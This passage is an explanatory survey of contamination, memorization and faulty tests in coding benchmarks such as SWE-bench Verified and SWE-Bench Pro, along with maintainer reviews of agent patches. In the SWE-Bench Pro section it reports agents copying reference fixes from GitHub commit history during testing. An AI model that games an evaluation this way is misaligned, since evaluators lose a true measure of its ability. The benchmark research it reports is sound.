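Gemini attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of exposure, so its 14.4-point drop is probably larger than it would have been on the whole benchmark. Renaming caused most of the decline in scores, and rewording the issues caused almost none. On one Django task, an agent needed 217 steps instead of 37 to reach the same patch.

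But the disguise could make a task harder even for someone who had never seen Django, because any programmer can guess roughly what a class called "QuerySet" does, while "LedgerSuite" is misleading. To check this, Chen, Yang and colleagues also disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. If its score had fallen by the same proportion as on Verified, it would have solved 14 or 15 of the disguised tasks. The difference of four or five tasks is only weak support for the researchers' explanation.

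### Training on near-duplicates

A model can also train on a problem that is equivalent to a test problem but worded differently. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for such pairs in the data behind Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. One problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, is to turn a list of lists into a single list. The reference answer keeps a stack of lists still to unpack, while a function in the training data calls itself on each inner list. The code looks quite different, but a model that learned the function could use it to solve the MBPP problem.

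Every MBPP problem had a near-duplicate in the data, as did 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. AI companies filter test problems out of their training data mainly by looking for matching text. The most effective published filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones.

Spiesberger and colleagues trained three models on sets of 10,000 examples, with 500 near-duplicates of problems from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. The duplicates imitated only half of MuSR's problems, with four for each problem, which the researchers estimated was the natural rate. The models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than models trained without duplicates. A benchmark can therefore lose some of its value even if its questions never leak, because training on imitations of some questions can raise scores on the rest.

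The result for code was more encouraging. When the researchers trained Olmo 3 on near-duplicates of MBPP problems, its score on HumanEval also rose, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so it had learned something about short programs in general. They did not test SWE-bench, but training on large collections in SWE-bench's format, such as the one from Badertdinov and colleagues, might have a similar effect on SWE-bench scores.

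### Solutions in plain sight

Sometimes the material a model receives during the test contains the solution. Song cites a manual check by Aleithan and colleagues, who found that 32.67% of successful SWE-bench patches involved a solution given in the issue or its comments. Brand and Denain object to calling this a leak because people who report bugs often suggest a fix, many projects ask them to, and a human engineer would have the same help.

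That is a good defense of the tasks as realistic, but the hints still make them easier. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, looked at Verified tasks whose patches were probably missing from the models' training data. Among 61 of these that leading systems consistently solved, 21 had issues containing an explicit hint. One issue suggested raising a particular kind of error, which is what the gold patch does. None of the 25 tasks that the systems consistently failed had such a hint.

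Git keeps every past version of a project, so a careless copy of a repository can include versions made after the issue was reported. An agent can then look up the official fix. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found this fault in SWE-bench Multilingual, because the software that prepared its tasks removed later history only from Python projects. When the remaining later history was deleted and eight models were retested, none scored higher than before, and Claude Opus 4.7 fell by 8.0 points. This is the easiest kind of contamination to fix, since deleting the later history doesn't require retraining a model or replacing a task.

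### How much exposure raised the scores

A model that can recall a fix when prompted did not necessarily use that memory during the test, or need it. It might have memorized the fix for django-11099 and still be able to solve the task without it. To estimate how much exposure raises a score, researchers have to compare tasks in the model's training data with similar tasks that are not in it.

Wu and colleagues attempted this for entries on the Verified leaderboard up to October 2025. They first tested whether a model had trained on a repository by checking if it could complete rare, repeated snippets from it. Then they checked whether each gold patch was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. They counted a task as contaminated if the patch was still there, and as clean if someone had removed or replaced it by then. For the Claude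 4 models, 174 of the 500 tasks were clean.

The top ten entries scored 5% to 12% lower on the clean tasks, in relative terms. But the clean tasks also tend to be longer. Tasks estimated to take one to four hours make up 14% of the clean set and 8% of the full benchmark. The last column below corrects for this by weighting each task length by its share of the full benchmark.

| System | All 500 tasks | Clean tasks | Clean tasks, reweighted |
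|---|---|---|---|
| Best GPT-4 entry | 22.4% | 12.9% | 15.0% |
| OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet | 70.4% | 62.1% | 65.1% |
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed | 78.8% | 74.7% | 77.6% |

After this correction, the leading entry in the study (TRAE) loses about one point and OpenHands loses about five. GPT-4, released in 2023, loses a third of its score. Wu and colleagues found the same trend without the correction, with the relative drop shrinking from 42.5% for GPT-4 to 5.2% for the best entry of 2025. They conclude that newer models rely less on memory and that the leaderboard still reflected real progress.

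They also emphasize that all of the top ten entries lost more than 20% on the tasks of one to four hours. This drop is less serious than it sounds, because there were at most 25 clean tasks of that length. TRAE solved nine of the 25; at its usual rate, it would have solved about eleven. Seven of the ten entries also used Claude 4 models, so the ten results are not independent.

The estimate could be off in either direction. The model may have read about the fix for a "clean" task in release notes or a discussion, as GPT-5.2 apparently did with edit_only, which would make the real inflation larger than estimated. But code that developers later replaced may have been unusually troublesome, which would lower scores on the clean tasks for reasons unrelated to memory.

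Having seen a solution in training doesn't guarantee that a model will solve the task. The top ten entries all failed 30 tasks whose patches were probably in their training data, and in 16 of these they changed the wrong part of the code.

Disguising the repositories lowered models' scores by 6 to 14 points, more than most of these corrected figures, but it also removed the advantage of familiarity with the projects. The clean tasks leave that advantage in place because they come from the same 12 projects as the others. Having seen the patches probably added a few points to the scores of the leading systems of 2025, and familiarity with the projects somewhat more. Neither effect comes close to explaining the rise from 22% to 81%, but a few points are enough to change the order of the leading models, whose scores were that close together. The study does not cover GPT-5.2 or the other models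 in OpenAI's probe.

### Why a few famous projects cause both problems

SWE-bench uses popular, well-tested projects, which are also attractive training data for language models. Wu and colleagues found all 12 of Verified's projects and about 79% of its gold patches in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training. SWE-bench also accepts only pull requests that a maintainer has merged, which adds to the exposure because a merged fix becomes part of every later copy of the project until someone replaces it. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, so people have had plenty of time to copy and discuss the solutions.

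The benchmark is also narrow because it draws on the same few projects, five of which supply more than 80% of the tasks. A model very familiar with Django has a head start on nearly half of the benchmark, but would lose that advantage on a company's private code.

One skill this hides is finding one's way around an unfamiliar codebase. In *RepoMirage* (2026), Chen, Yang and colleagues found that GPT-5 looked at only one file in 53.8% of the Verified tasks it solved, and at no more than three in 88%. This is partly because more than 80% of the tasks require changes to a single file. But when the researchers disguised the repositories, more than 80% of the agents' extra steps went into exploring the code rather than editing or testing it, and the agents had been able to skip much of that exploration on the original benchmark.

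Collecting newer issues from the same 12 projects would remove the memorized patches, but the models would still have been trained on code from those projects. Using private code would solve both problems, but the tasks would still be code-only changes if the makers kept SWE-bench's filters.

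## SWE-Bench Pro: a cleaner sample of the same kind of task

Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, did use private code for part of SWE-Bench Pro, which it released in September 2025. The benchmark has 1,865 tasks, which Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, divide into three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Projects | Source of the code | Access to the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
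| Public | 731 | 11 | Public projects with copyleft licences | Open to anyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Public projects with copyleft licences | Private |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Private code bought from startups | Private, but Scale AI publishes scores |

The scores below are for the public set unless stated otherwise.

### What changed and what stayed the same

Deng and colleagues excluded trivial changes of up to ten lines from SWE-Bench Pro. By their count, 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need only one or two lines changed. They also allowed at most 100 tasks per project, so no project dominates the way Django dominates Verified, and they included tasks in Go, JavaScript and TypeScript as well as Python.

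The descriptions changed even more. One task began as a one-line commit message (the note attached to a saved change) about importing contacts in the vCard 4.0 format. The rewritten version explains what goes wrong, how to reproduce it and what should happen instead. Each task also has a list of requirements and, where necessary, an "interface" that gives the names and inputs of any new functions the tests will call.

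The interface in SWE-Bench Pro can specify the names of new functions, so the benchmark can include new features like the library's text reminders, which SWE-bench would discard. It can also include code changes that have no issue, because Deng and colleagues started from pairs of consecutive commits and wrote the descriptions themselves. Both differences let in more new features, which widens coverage a little.

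The drawback is that the model has even less requirements work to do. When Deng and colleagues removed the requirements and interfaces, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%. They attribute the drop largely to tests rejecting valid solutions that used names different from those in the tests. Doing well with the full description therefore shows that a model can follow a detailed specification, but doesn't show whether it could have written one.

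The tasks still come from project history, and the original developers' tests still grade them. Reviewers dropped tests that were irrelevant or too broad but did not rewrite the rest. Documentation, deployment and review still do not affect the score unless a test checks them.

### Testing the defences

Each set has its own defence against contamination. Deng and colleagues expected AI companies to avoid training on copyleft code for legal reasons, because a copyleft licence requires people who distribute software built on the code to release that software on the same terms. The startups' code was never public, so models had little opportunity to train on it. The held-out set is for detecting overfitting, because a system tuned to the public tasks should do noticeably worse on the held-out ones. But holding back a task doesn't hide its solution, which is still in the public project's history.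 Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark, may have the same weakness. Snorkel AI says that half of the benchmark's 100 tasks are private, but that all of them come from real pull requests.

In February 2026, OpenAI questioned models about SWE-Bench Pro as it had about Verified. It found fewer and milder signs of exposure, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. This is good evidence of an improvement, although OpenAI gave no count.

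The copyleft defence can fail because people copy public code. *AgentSeal*, a forum post by the makers of an auditing tool, reports finding text from the gold patches in other public repositories for 234 of the 731 tasks. Some of these copies may be newer than the models, and a public copy doesn't prove that anyone trained on it. The post also counts 76 source repositories for a set that has 11, so its figures need checking.

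Models score lower on the commercial set than on the public one. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public tasks in one set of runs and 17.8% on the commercial ones, and GPT-5 scored 25.9% and 15.7%. A year later, Morph, a vendor that follows Scale AI's leaderboards, reported that the leading model, Muse Spark 1.1, scored 61.5% on the public set and 51.5% on the commercial one. Exposure to the public projects could explain the gap, but so could harder code at the startups.

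The largest leaks found so far occurred during the test itself. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied fixes from the projects' commit history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 accounted for about 16 percentage points of its score. Cutting off the agent's internet access prevents this copying, which no licence could have done.

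### The rise from 23.3% to 80.3%

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that leading models improved from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public set in eight months. The starting figure makes the improvement look faster than it was. It matches GPT-5's score at medium effort in runs that Deng and colleagues limited to 50 turns and $2 per task. Scale AI later acknowledged that these limits held scores down. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% under them and 42.7% in Deng and colleagues' main results, which appear to use looser limits. The best model in those results, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 43.6%.

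The newsletter Natural20 attributes the 80.3% to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026. The rise from 43.6% is about 37 points, which is still fast, though scaffolds and access to solutions may account for some of it.

### OpenAI's audit

In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, based on their descriptions, their tests and models' attempts at them. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two separate ways. In the first, AI agents inspected the repositories and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of all 731). In the second, five experienced engineers reviewed each task, forming an opinion before they saw the filter's analysis, and judged 249 broken (34.1%).

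OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories:

- **Overly strict tests** are what OpenAI called narrow tests in its audit of Verified.
- **Underspecified prompts** are its new name for the problem of wide tests: the description omits a requirement that the tests enforce.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little, so an incomplete solution passes.
- **Misleading prompts** contradict the tests or point to the wrong behavior. In a task from Open Library, The Decoder reports, the description asks for one space and the hidden test expects two.

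The engineers chose low test coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The true number of broken tasks could be higher than either group's total, because the 445 tasks that passed the automated filter got no closer review.

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation it had made in February. It asked for new benchmarks written by experienced developers but didn't name a replacement.

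### Why there is no ceiling at 70%

A model can score above 70% even if 30% of the tasks are broken, because it can pass some of the broken ones. Mythos 5 had already passed 587 of the 731 tasks. Even if it solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 of the tasks that the agents judged broken, or 105 by the engineers' count.

The invented example below shows how this can happen. Two models are equally good at programming and write correct solutions to the same 80 of 100 tasks. Model B was also trained on the projects' release notes and learned unstated details that some tests require.

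| Kind of task | Tasks | Correct solutions by each model | Passed by A | Passed by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 70 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Hidden requirement | 20 | 16 | 5 | 16 |
| Weak tests | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 71 | 82 |

The tests reject 11 of Model A's correct solutions, which makes its score too low. They also accept two incomplete solutions from Model B, which makes its score slightly too high. Exposure accounts for the entire 11-point gap between the models. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a restrictive test can reward "resemblance to an undisclosed reference implementation".

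A's five lucky passes are realistic. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) found that the top 30 entries on Verified solved an average of 31% of the tasks with overly strict tests and 88% of the others. Programmers often make the same choice as the original developer without being told.

### An independent audit and a reply from the makers

Aggarwal and Hu also audited SWE-Bench Pro. Two language models read each task's description and tests, and the audit flagged a task only if both judged that a reasonable, correct solution could fail. On tasks that earlier audits had already classified, this method flagged 89% of the overly strict ones and 4% of the sound ones, although the sound tasks all came from Verified. It flagged 35% of SWE-Bench Pro and 23% of Verified, so SWE-Bench Pro's tests are no fairer, though it may be less contaminated. The added requirements evidently didn't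 cover everything the tests check, perhaps because larger changes have more details to test.

The benchmark's makers largely accepted the criticism. Jeff Da, who helped lead the original work, also helped lead SWE-Bench Pro V2, released in October 2026. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, a total of 480 (66%). This is compatible with OpenAI's figure of 30%, because about half of the 480 had faults in the grading software or the test environment.

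Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the reviews. If a hidden test checked behavior that the description didn't mention, they added it to the description. In one case, a program that lists installed Mac applications had to report "Sample", but the original description had led models to report "Sample.app". A second engineer, who had seen neither the old task nor the gold patch, then had to solve the revised task from its text alone.

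Most of the 480 tasks had faults that can make a correct solution fail. Only 56 had faults that can make a task too easy, because the description gave away the answer or the tests were too weak. In one of these, a model could write a cache that stored nothing and still pass. Dan and colleagues discarded 33 of the 34 tasks with weak tests instead of writing new tests. New tests can easily be too strict. When another team strengthened the tests in Verified, it found that its additions to 53 of the 500 tasks were tied to the gold patch.

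On the remaining 642 tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest of the 11 models tested, at 87.2%. The agents could contact only the model's own server, so they couldn't look up the fixes. Faulty tasks had therefore probably caused many of the leading models' earlier failures. The models may also have remembered fixes from training, since the fixes are older than the models, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking the internet doesn't prevent this. Either way, the best models score so high that V2 can measure almost no further progress. Its clearer descriptions also make its tasks less like requests such as the library's one sentence about reminders.

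### Screening for memorized tasks

AI companies have begun to check their models' answers for signs of memorization. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had a Claude model read each patch and estimate the probability that it came from memory. Copied code and distinctive comments raised the estimate, but similarities that any competent programmer would produce did not. A separate, simpler program searched for comments copied word for word. Anthropic removed a task from every model's score if Mythos Preview or any comparison model seemed to have memorized it. It repeated the comparison at different probability thresholds and concluded that memorization did not explain the new model's improvement.

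Excluding tasks flagged for possible memorization is a fair way to compare models, but companies don't always publish enough for others to check the results. Anthropic announced a score of 64.3% on SWE-Bench Pro for Claude Opus 4.7, and said that the model's lead over Opus 4.6 held without the tasks its screens had flagged. It didn't list those tasks or give the score without them. Screening for copied text can also miss cases where a model remembers only a detail of the solution. If a model remembers that Django called a parameter "edit_only" but writes the rest of the code itself, the patch may contain nothing suspicious.

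### Collecting new tasks continuously

A benchmark can stay ahead of the training data by adding recent issues, as SWE-bench-Live does. *SWE-rebench* (2025) automates the collection of these issues, and its first test set had 294 tasks from 169 projects. It also argues for new tasks on the grounds that developers often tune their scaffolds on parts of SWE-bench, which can raise scores even for models that weren't trained on the answers.

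New tasks reduce contamination only until newer models train on the published fixes, so they have to be replaced constantly. That makes scores from different months hard to compare, since a score may fall after an update only because the new tasks are harder. The best evidence that new tasks help is still the small test by Chen, Yang and colleagues, which used newer tasks from SWE-rebench.

This remedy does little to widen coverage. When tasks come from 169 projects, a model gains less from knowing Django well, but the type of task is the same. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SWE-rebench* page describes each task as a GitHub issue and a copy of the repository, with fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests to grade the patch. Chen, Yang and colleagues write that such collections are small and cover a limited range of issues. New pull requests also come with tests written to check one particular solution,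 so the faults OpenAI found are likely to recur.

### Writing private tasks

If an engineer invents a task and keeps the solution private, there is no published fix for a model to memorize. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for 100 tasks written by engineers from the talent network Toptal. The tasks cover 87 open-source projects and 11 languages. The median request is 148 words long, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines, more than four times the average in SWE-Bench Pro.

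Task authors chose projects they knew well and could not reuse a bug that someone had already fixed in public. Vrdoljak and colleagues compared the finished tasks with almost 500,000 records from 93 public datasets and found no duplicates. They published 24 tasks and kept 76 private.

They also tried to avoid the faults in SWE-Bench Pro. A request describes what the author wants but not how to do it, and the agent must be able to find any other facts it needs in the repository. Before release, each grader had to give full marks to the reference solution and zero to both the original code and a change that only added comments. For 35 tasks, the grader also had to accept a different correct solution.

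Agents can earn partial credit. Suppose the library's reminders were a task with three criteria: sending the message on time (worth 0.5), cancelling it after a renewal (0.3) and texting only members who have agreed (0.2). The task's author could make consent a "blocker" with a cap of 0.6. An agent that failed only the consent criterion would earn 0.8 from the other two, but the cap would reduce its score to 0.6. The author could also add a "gate", such as a rule against editing the project's existing tests. An agent that broke this rule would score zero.

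In October 2026, Vrdoljak and colleagues tested seven models with five attempts at each task:

| Model | Average score | Attempts with full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% |

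The last column is closer to an ordinary pass rate. Vrdoljak and colleagues deliberately selected tasks that leading models found hard, so these low figures don't mean that the models fail most engineering tasks. The benchmark does separate models that score similarly elsewhere. On DeepSWE, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were within 0.9 points of the top two models in this table, but here the four span almost 35 points.

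The difference between the top two models is not statistically significant, and the rule on reruns may have favored Opus 5.5. Vrdoljak and colleagues excluded and reran attempts that reached the step or output limit, including 27 by Opus 5.5 and none by GPT-6 Astra. If those 27 had counted as zeros, Opus 5.5 would have averaged about 64%, level with GPT-6 Astra.

Writing tasks privately protects against memorized patches better than a copyleft licence does, as long as the tasks stay private. Models can still be familiar with the projects, whose code is public and probably in their training data.

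It doesn't guarantee good tasks either. In an audit for *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a language model rated the tests as good enough for 110 of DeepSWE's 113 hand-written tasks, but for only 461 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. It also accepted the tests for 278 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual, which come from project history like those in SWE-Bench Pro, so the source of the tasks can't be the only problem with SWE-Bench Pro. Another audit, *TestJack* (2026), found unclear descriptions in 29 of the DeepSWE tasks. In these, most of the passing solutions left out something that the reference solution does but the description doesn't mention, so it is hard to say whether those solutions are complete.

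ExpertCrowd-SWE also widens coverage somewhat. Task authors could combine a data migration with compatibility for existing users, or a refactoring with better tests. They could apply to write tasks in four areas, including infrastructure. But each task still starts from a written request and ends with a patch. Programs alone grade 90 of the 100 tasks, and criteria judged by a language model carry less than 1% of the benchmark's total weight. Authors are instructed to consider whether a maintainer would merge the change, but no maintainer reads the agents' patches before scoring.

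## Maintainers review patches that passed the tests

In March 2026, METR published a study in which maintainers reviewed agents' patches. It found that projects would not merge roughly half of the solutions that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. The tasks were small changes to source code, mostly bug fixes, which are the part of software engineering that benchmarks cover best.

An earlier, smaller METR study, *Research Update* (2025), covers 18 tasks from two open-source projects. Agents often wrote working code that still wasn't usable as it stood, because its tests, formatting or general quality fell short. METR's own staff reviewed the code, and the human solutions changed more than 500 lines on average. In the new study, the reviewers had the authority to merge, and the human solutions changed about 17 lines on average.

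### Four maintainers and 296 patches

Two of the four maintainers came from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, a tool for running Python tests. These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in Verified. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The maintainers reviewed 296 of these patches as pull requests on GitHub, in private copies of the projects restored to their state at the time of the issue. METR mixed in 47 gold patches, the benchmark's human-written reference solutions. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the pull requests but not which ones. They accepted each one or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable.

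For the main analysis, METR used only the 265 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests and counted every failing patch as rejected. The maintainers saw the same issue several times with patches from different models, which could have made their reviews stricter or more lenient over time. METR checked and found no sign of either.

### Human patches as a baseline

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the gold patches, although their projects had merged all of them. They judged the average gold patch 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over final details on which two maintainers of the same project might disagree.

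If reviewers turn down a third of the changes that were once good enough, their raw acceptance rate for AI patches will be too low as well. METR therefore divides it by the rate for human patches:

adjusted rate = raw acceptance rate ÷ 68%

Suppose a model submits 100 patches, of which 50 are as good as the gold patches. Maintainers accept 34 of those 50 (68%) and reject the other 66 patches. The raw acceptance rate is 34%. Dividing it by 68% gives an adjusted rate of 50%, the true share of good patches. The automated score needs no such adjustment because all the gold patches pass the tests.

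The example works only if maintainers never accept a bad patch by mistake. If they sometimes do, the adjusted rate is too high. The models' adjusted rates could also be too low, because a maintainer who recognized an old patch might have approved it for that reason, which would raise the baseline. The 68% baseline comes from only 47 patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's error bars don't include.

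### A gap of 24 points

After the adjustment, maintainers' acceptance was 24.2 percentage points below the automated score on average. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together the two gaps imply roughly these averages for the five models:

| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Automated score | 58% |
| Maintainers' acceptance, adjusted | 33% |
| Maintainers' acceptance, raw | 23% |

For every 58 patches that passed the tests, the maintainers accepted 23 and rejected 35. With the adjustment, they in effect rejected 25 of the 58, or about 43%, which METR rounds to "roughly half".

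Most of the obvious objections don't eliminate the gap. It would still be about 16 points if the true baseline were as low as 55%, and about 30 if it were as high as 81%. It appears in all three projects, ranging from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. Even when METR counted every patch that the maintainer thought was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, the scores were still about half the automated ones.

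METR's assumption that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests is more open to doubt, because some of the tests are too strict, as OpenAI found. METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. At that rate, the gap shrinks by about two points. But METR didn't choose these patches at random, so the true rate could be higher. If maintainers would have accepted a fifth of the failing patches, the gap would be about 12 points instead of 24. The share of passing patches that maintainers refused doesn't depend on this assumption, so it is the safer figure to quote.

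METR also converts the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it is about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. These figures describe the same decisions as the 24-point gap, although the difference looks larger. Verified has few long tasks, so the estimates are rough, and a moderate change in the success rate can change them a lot.

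### The weaker evidence on progress

Maintainers' acceptance rate also rose more slowly than the automated score across successive models. The difference was 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5, so it could be due to chance. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the score. METR calls the evidence weak, and the study does not prove that real progress is slower than benchmark progress.

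Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on 60 of the reviewed tasks, compared with 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work. Many of the newly passing patches fell short on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed only three more tasks than Opus, but it improved mainly in code quality, and maintainer acceptance rose more than it had with Opus. GPT-5 passed 61 tasks, about as many as Sonnet 4.5, but its code quality was much worse.

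### Reasons for refusal

The maintainers could give three main reasons for refusing a patch: it didn't do what the issue asked, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. Better tests would help with only some of these problems.

Tests ought to catch failures of the core function. Suppose a patch stops the library's system from sending two reminders when the clocks go back, but reminders now fail to arrive when the clocks go forward. If the hidden test covers only the autumn change, the patch passes, and one more test would catch the error. *SWE-Proof* (2026) automates the search for such cases. It gives an AI agent a formal description of the correct behavior and has the agent look for an input on which a patch that passed the tests goes wrong. Writing tests specially for a benchmark also seems to help. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that an independent judge disputed the verdicts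 of DeepSWE's hand-written checks in 1.4% of runs, compared with 32.4% for the tests that SWE-Bench Pro took from its source projects.

Running each project's whole test suite would reveal some of the damage to other code, but detecting the rest would require tests that nobody has written. Simon Ritter, deputy chief technical officer of the software company Azul, says in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) that maintainers can spot this kind of damage because they know the whole codebase, and that a rejection may mean the project has too few tests. He also notes that maintainers seldom gave breakage as their reason for rejecting a patch.

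Tests of behavior mostly can't measure code quality. Watanabe and colleagues give examples from live projects. The developers of ZenML, a machine-learning tool, closed a pull request written with Claude Code because it bypassed the project's own method for converting data for storage. Reviewers in another project rejected one because existing themes could do the same job more simply. Both changes could have worked perfectly. A linter, a program that checks code against style rules, can enforce naming and spacing but usually won't detect that a new function duplicates an old one. FrontierCode's written criteria from maintainers are an attempt to grade code quality automatically.

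Maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, compared with about 39% of the AI patches that had passed the tests. Ritter thinks judgements of quality are partly a matter of the maintainer's opinion, which is true, but the human patches were subject to the same opinions. METR warns against reading the comparison as a fair contest between people and models, because the people had usually revised their patches after feedback before the projects merged them.

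### What the study did not test

Each model had one attempt, no chance to respond to a review, and no special instructions about project standards. METR thinks better prompting would probably solve many of the quality problems. It therefore doesn't claim to have found a basic limit on what the models can do. OpenAI's added instruction for FrontierCode is an example of such prompting.

Other choices favored the models. METR deleted leftover debugging files from the patches and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, even though many projects would require them. The maintainers had no continuous integration, the software that runs a project's tests and style checks on every proposed change, but METR told them that the patches had passed automated tests.

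The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the review with models from 2026, so the current size of the gap is unknown. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, Joel Becker, one of the study's four authors, argued that with capabilities doubling every three to six months, even a tenfold shortfall doesn't last long.

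Miguel de Icaza, who maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs, estimates that about 80% of its incoming pull requests now involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he writes that AI fixes went from "flat-out wrong" to roughly right within a year. This is only one project, and a fix that is roughly right may still not be ready to merge.

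### Agent pull requests in live projects

Acceptance rates in live projects are much higher than METR's. Watanabe and colleagues found that projects merged 83.8% of the 567 Claude Code pull requests in their sample from early 2025, and 91.0% of the pull requests that the same people had made without it. The difference from METR's results is probably due in part to how people use agents in live projects, where they choose which jobs to give the agent, can read its work before submitting it, and can revise it after a review. Projects merged about 46% of all the agent pull requests as first submitted, and about 53% of the human ones.

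A larger study, *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026), shows that a raw merge rate can be misleading. Its dataset contains 349,156 pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026 that changed infrastructure code, the files that define a system's servers, networks and access rights. Most coding benchmarks omit this kind of deployment work. The study separates agents that were openly identified from "silent" ones, whose involvement showed only in traces such as a co-author line in a commit.

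| Source of the pull request | Number | Merge rate | Difference from human ones in the same repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, no trace of an agent | 199,343 | 78.9% | – |
| Silent agent | 27,842 | 87.4% | −4.0 points |
| Disclosed agent | 10,779 | 76.3% | −10.4 points |

(The rest came from automation bots, which mostly update dependencies.)

Silent agents have the highest merge rate in the table, but within the same repository their pull requests are merged less often than people's. This is possible because silent agents tend to work in repositories with high merge rates. Maintainers merged 86.2% of human pull requests in repositories where silent agents were active, compared with 75.6% elsewhere. The within-repository comparison is therefore a better measure of how maintainers treat similar work, though it doesn't explain why they prefer one pull request to another.

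Disclosing that an agent wrote a patch may itself affect whether the patch is accepted. Projects merged 86.6% of GitHub Copilot's pull requests when a developer submitted the agent's work, and 70.3% when the agent opened the pull request. The developers may have checked the work first, or reviewers may distrust the label. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers and found some distrust. For refactorings that had passed all automatic checks, 146 respondents were less willing to accept an AI's version than a person's without further explanation, and only 21 were more willing. METR was therefore right to hide the source of its patches. But Barrak and colleagues also read 60 agent pull requests that projects had closed without merging, and only four of the closures were explicitly about the use of an agent.

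A closed pull request is often weak evidence about the quality of its code. Watanabe and colleagues could find no explanation for 64% of the unmerged agent pull requests in their sample. Another 12% were passed over for a different solution, and 5% were opened only to trigger automatic checks. Technical faults accounted for just over 4%. METR's maintainers had to give a reason every time, so its smaller sample is more useful for learning what is wrong with the patches.

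### Floods of pull requests and changing rules

Merge rates also depend on who submits work and what a project's rules allow. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examines pull requests that maintainers had flagged as "slop", meaning low-quality generated work. Their number rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Projects rarely merged them and typically closed them within three days. Some maintainers pointed to concrete faults such as a failed build, while others wrote only that the work looked AI-generated.

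In 2026, the Linux Foundation surveyed open-source projects about AI slop. About a quarter of incoming pull requests may be slop, and only 35% of projects have a formal policy that permits AI contributions (Rudra, 2026, *Red Hat Funded a Report*). The problem is worst in the largest projects, whose maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*).

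Maintainers have responded by changing whose work they review. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Andrew Lamb (2026), who helps maintain the database engine Apache DataFusion, describes contributors who submit ten or more pull requests in a day and answer review comments with what looks like unedited AI text. He plans to concentrate on people who use the software. Flue and tldraw refuse all outside pull requests and have their own agents write the changes, according to MacManus (2026) in *PRs NOT Welcome*. Under such a rule, a project would reject even a perfect patch from an outsider, though it might accept the same patch from its own agent.

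### Faults that survive a merge

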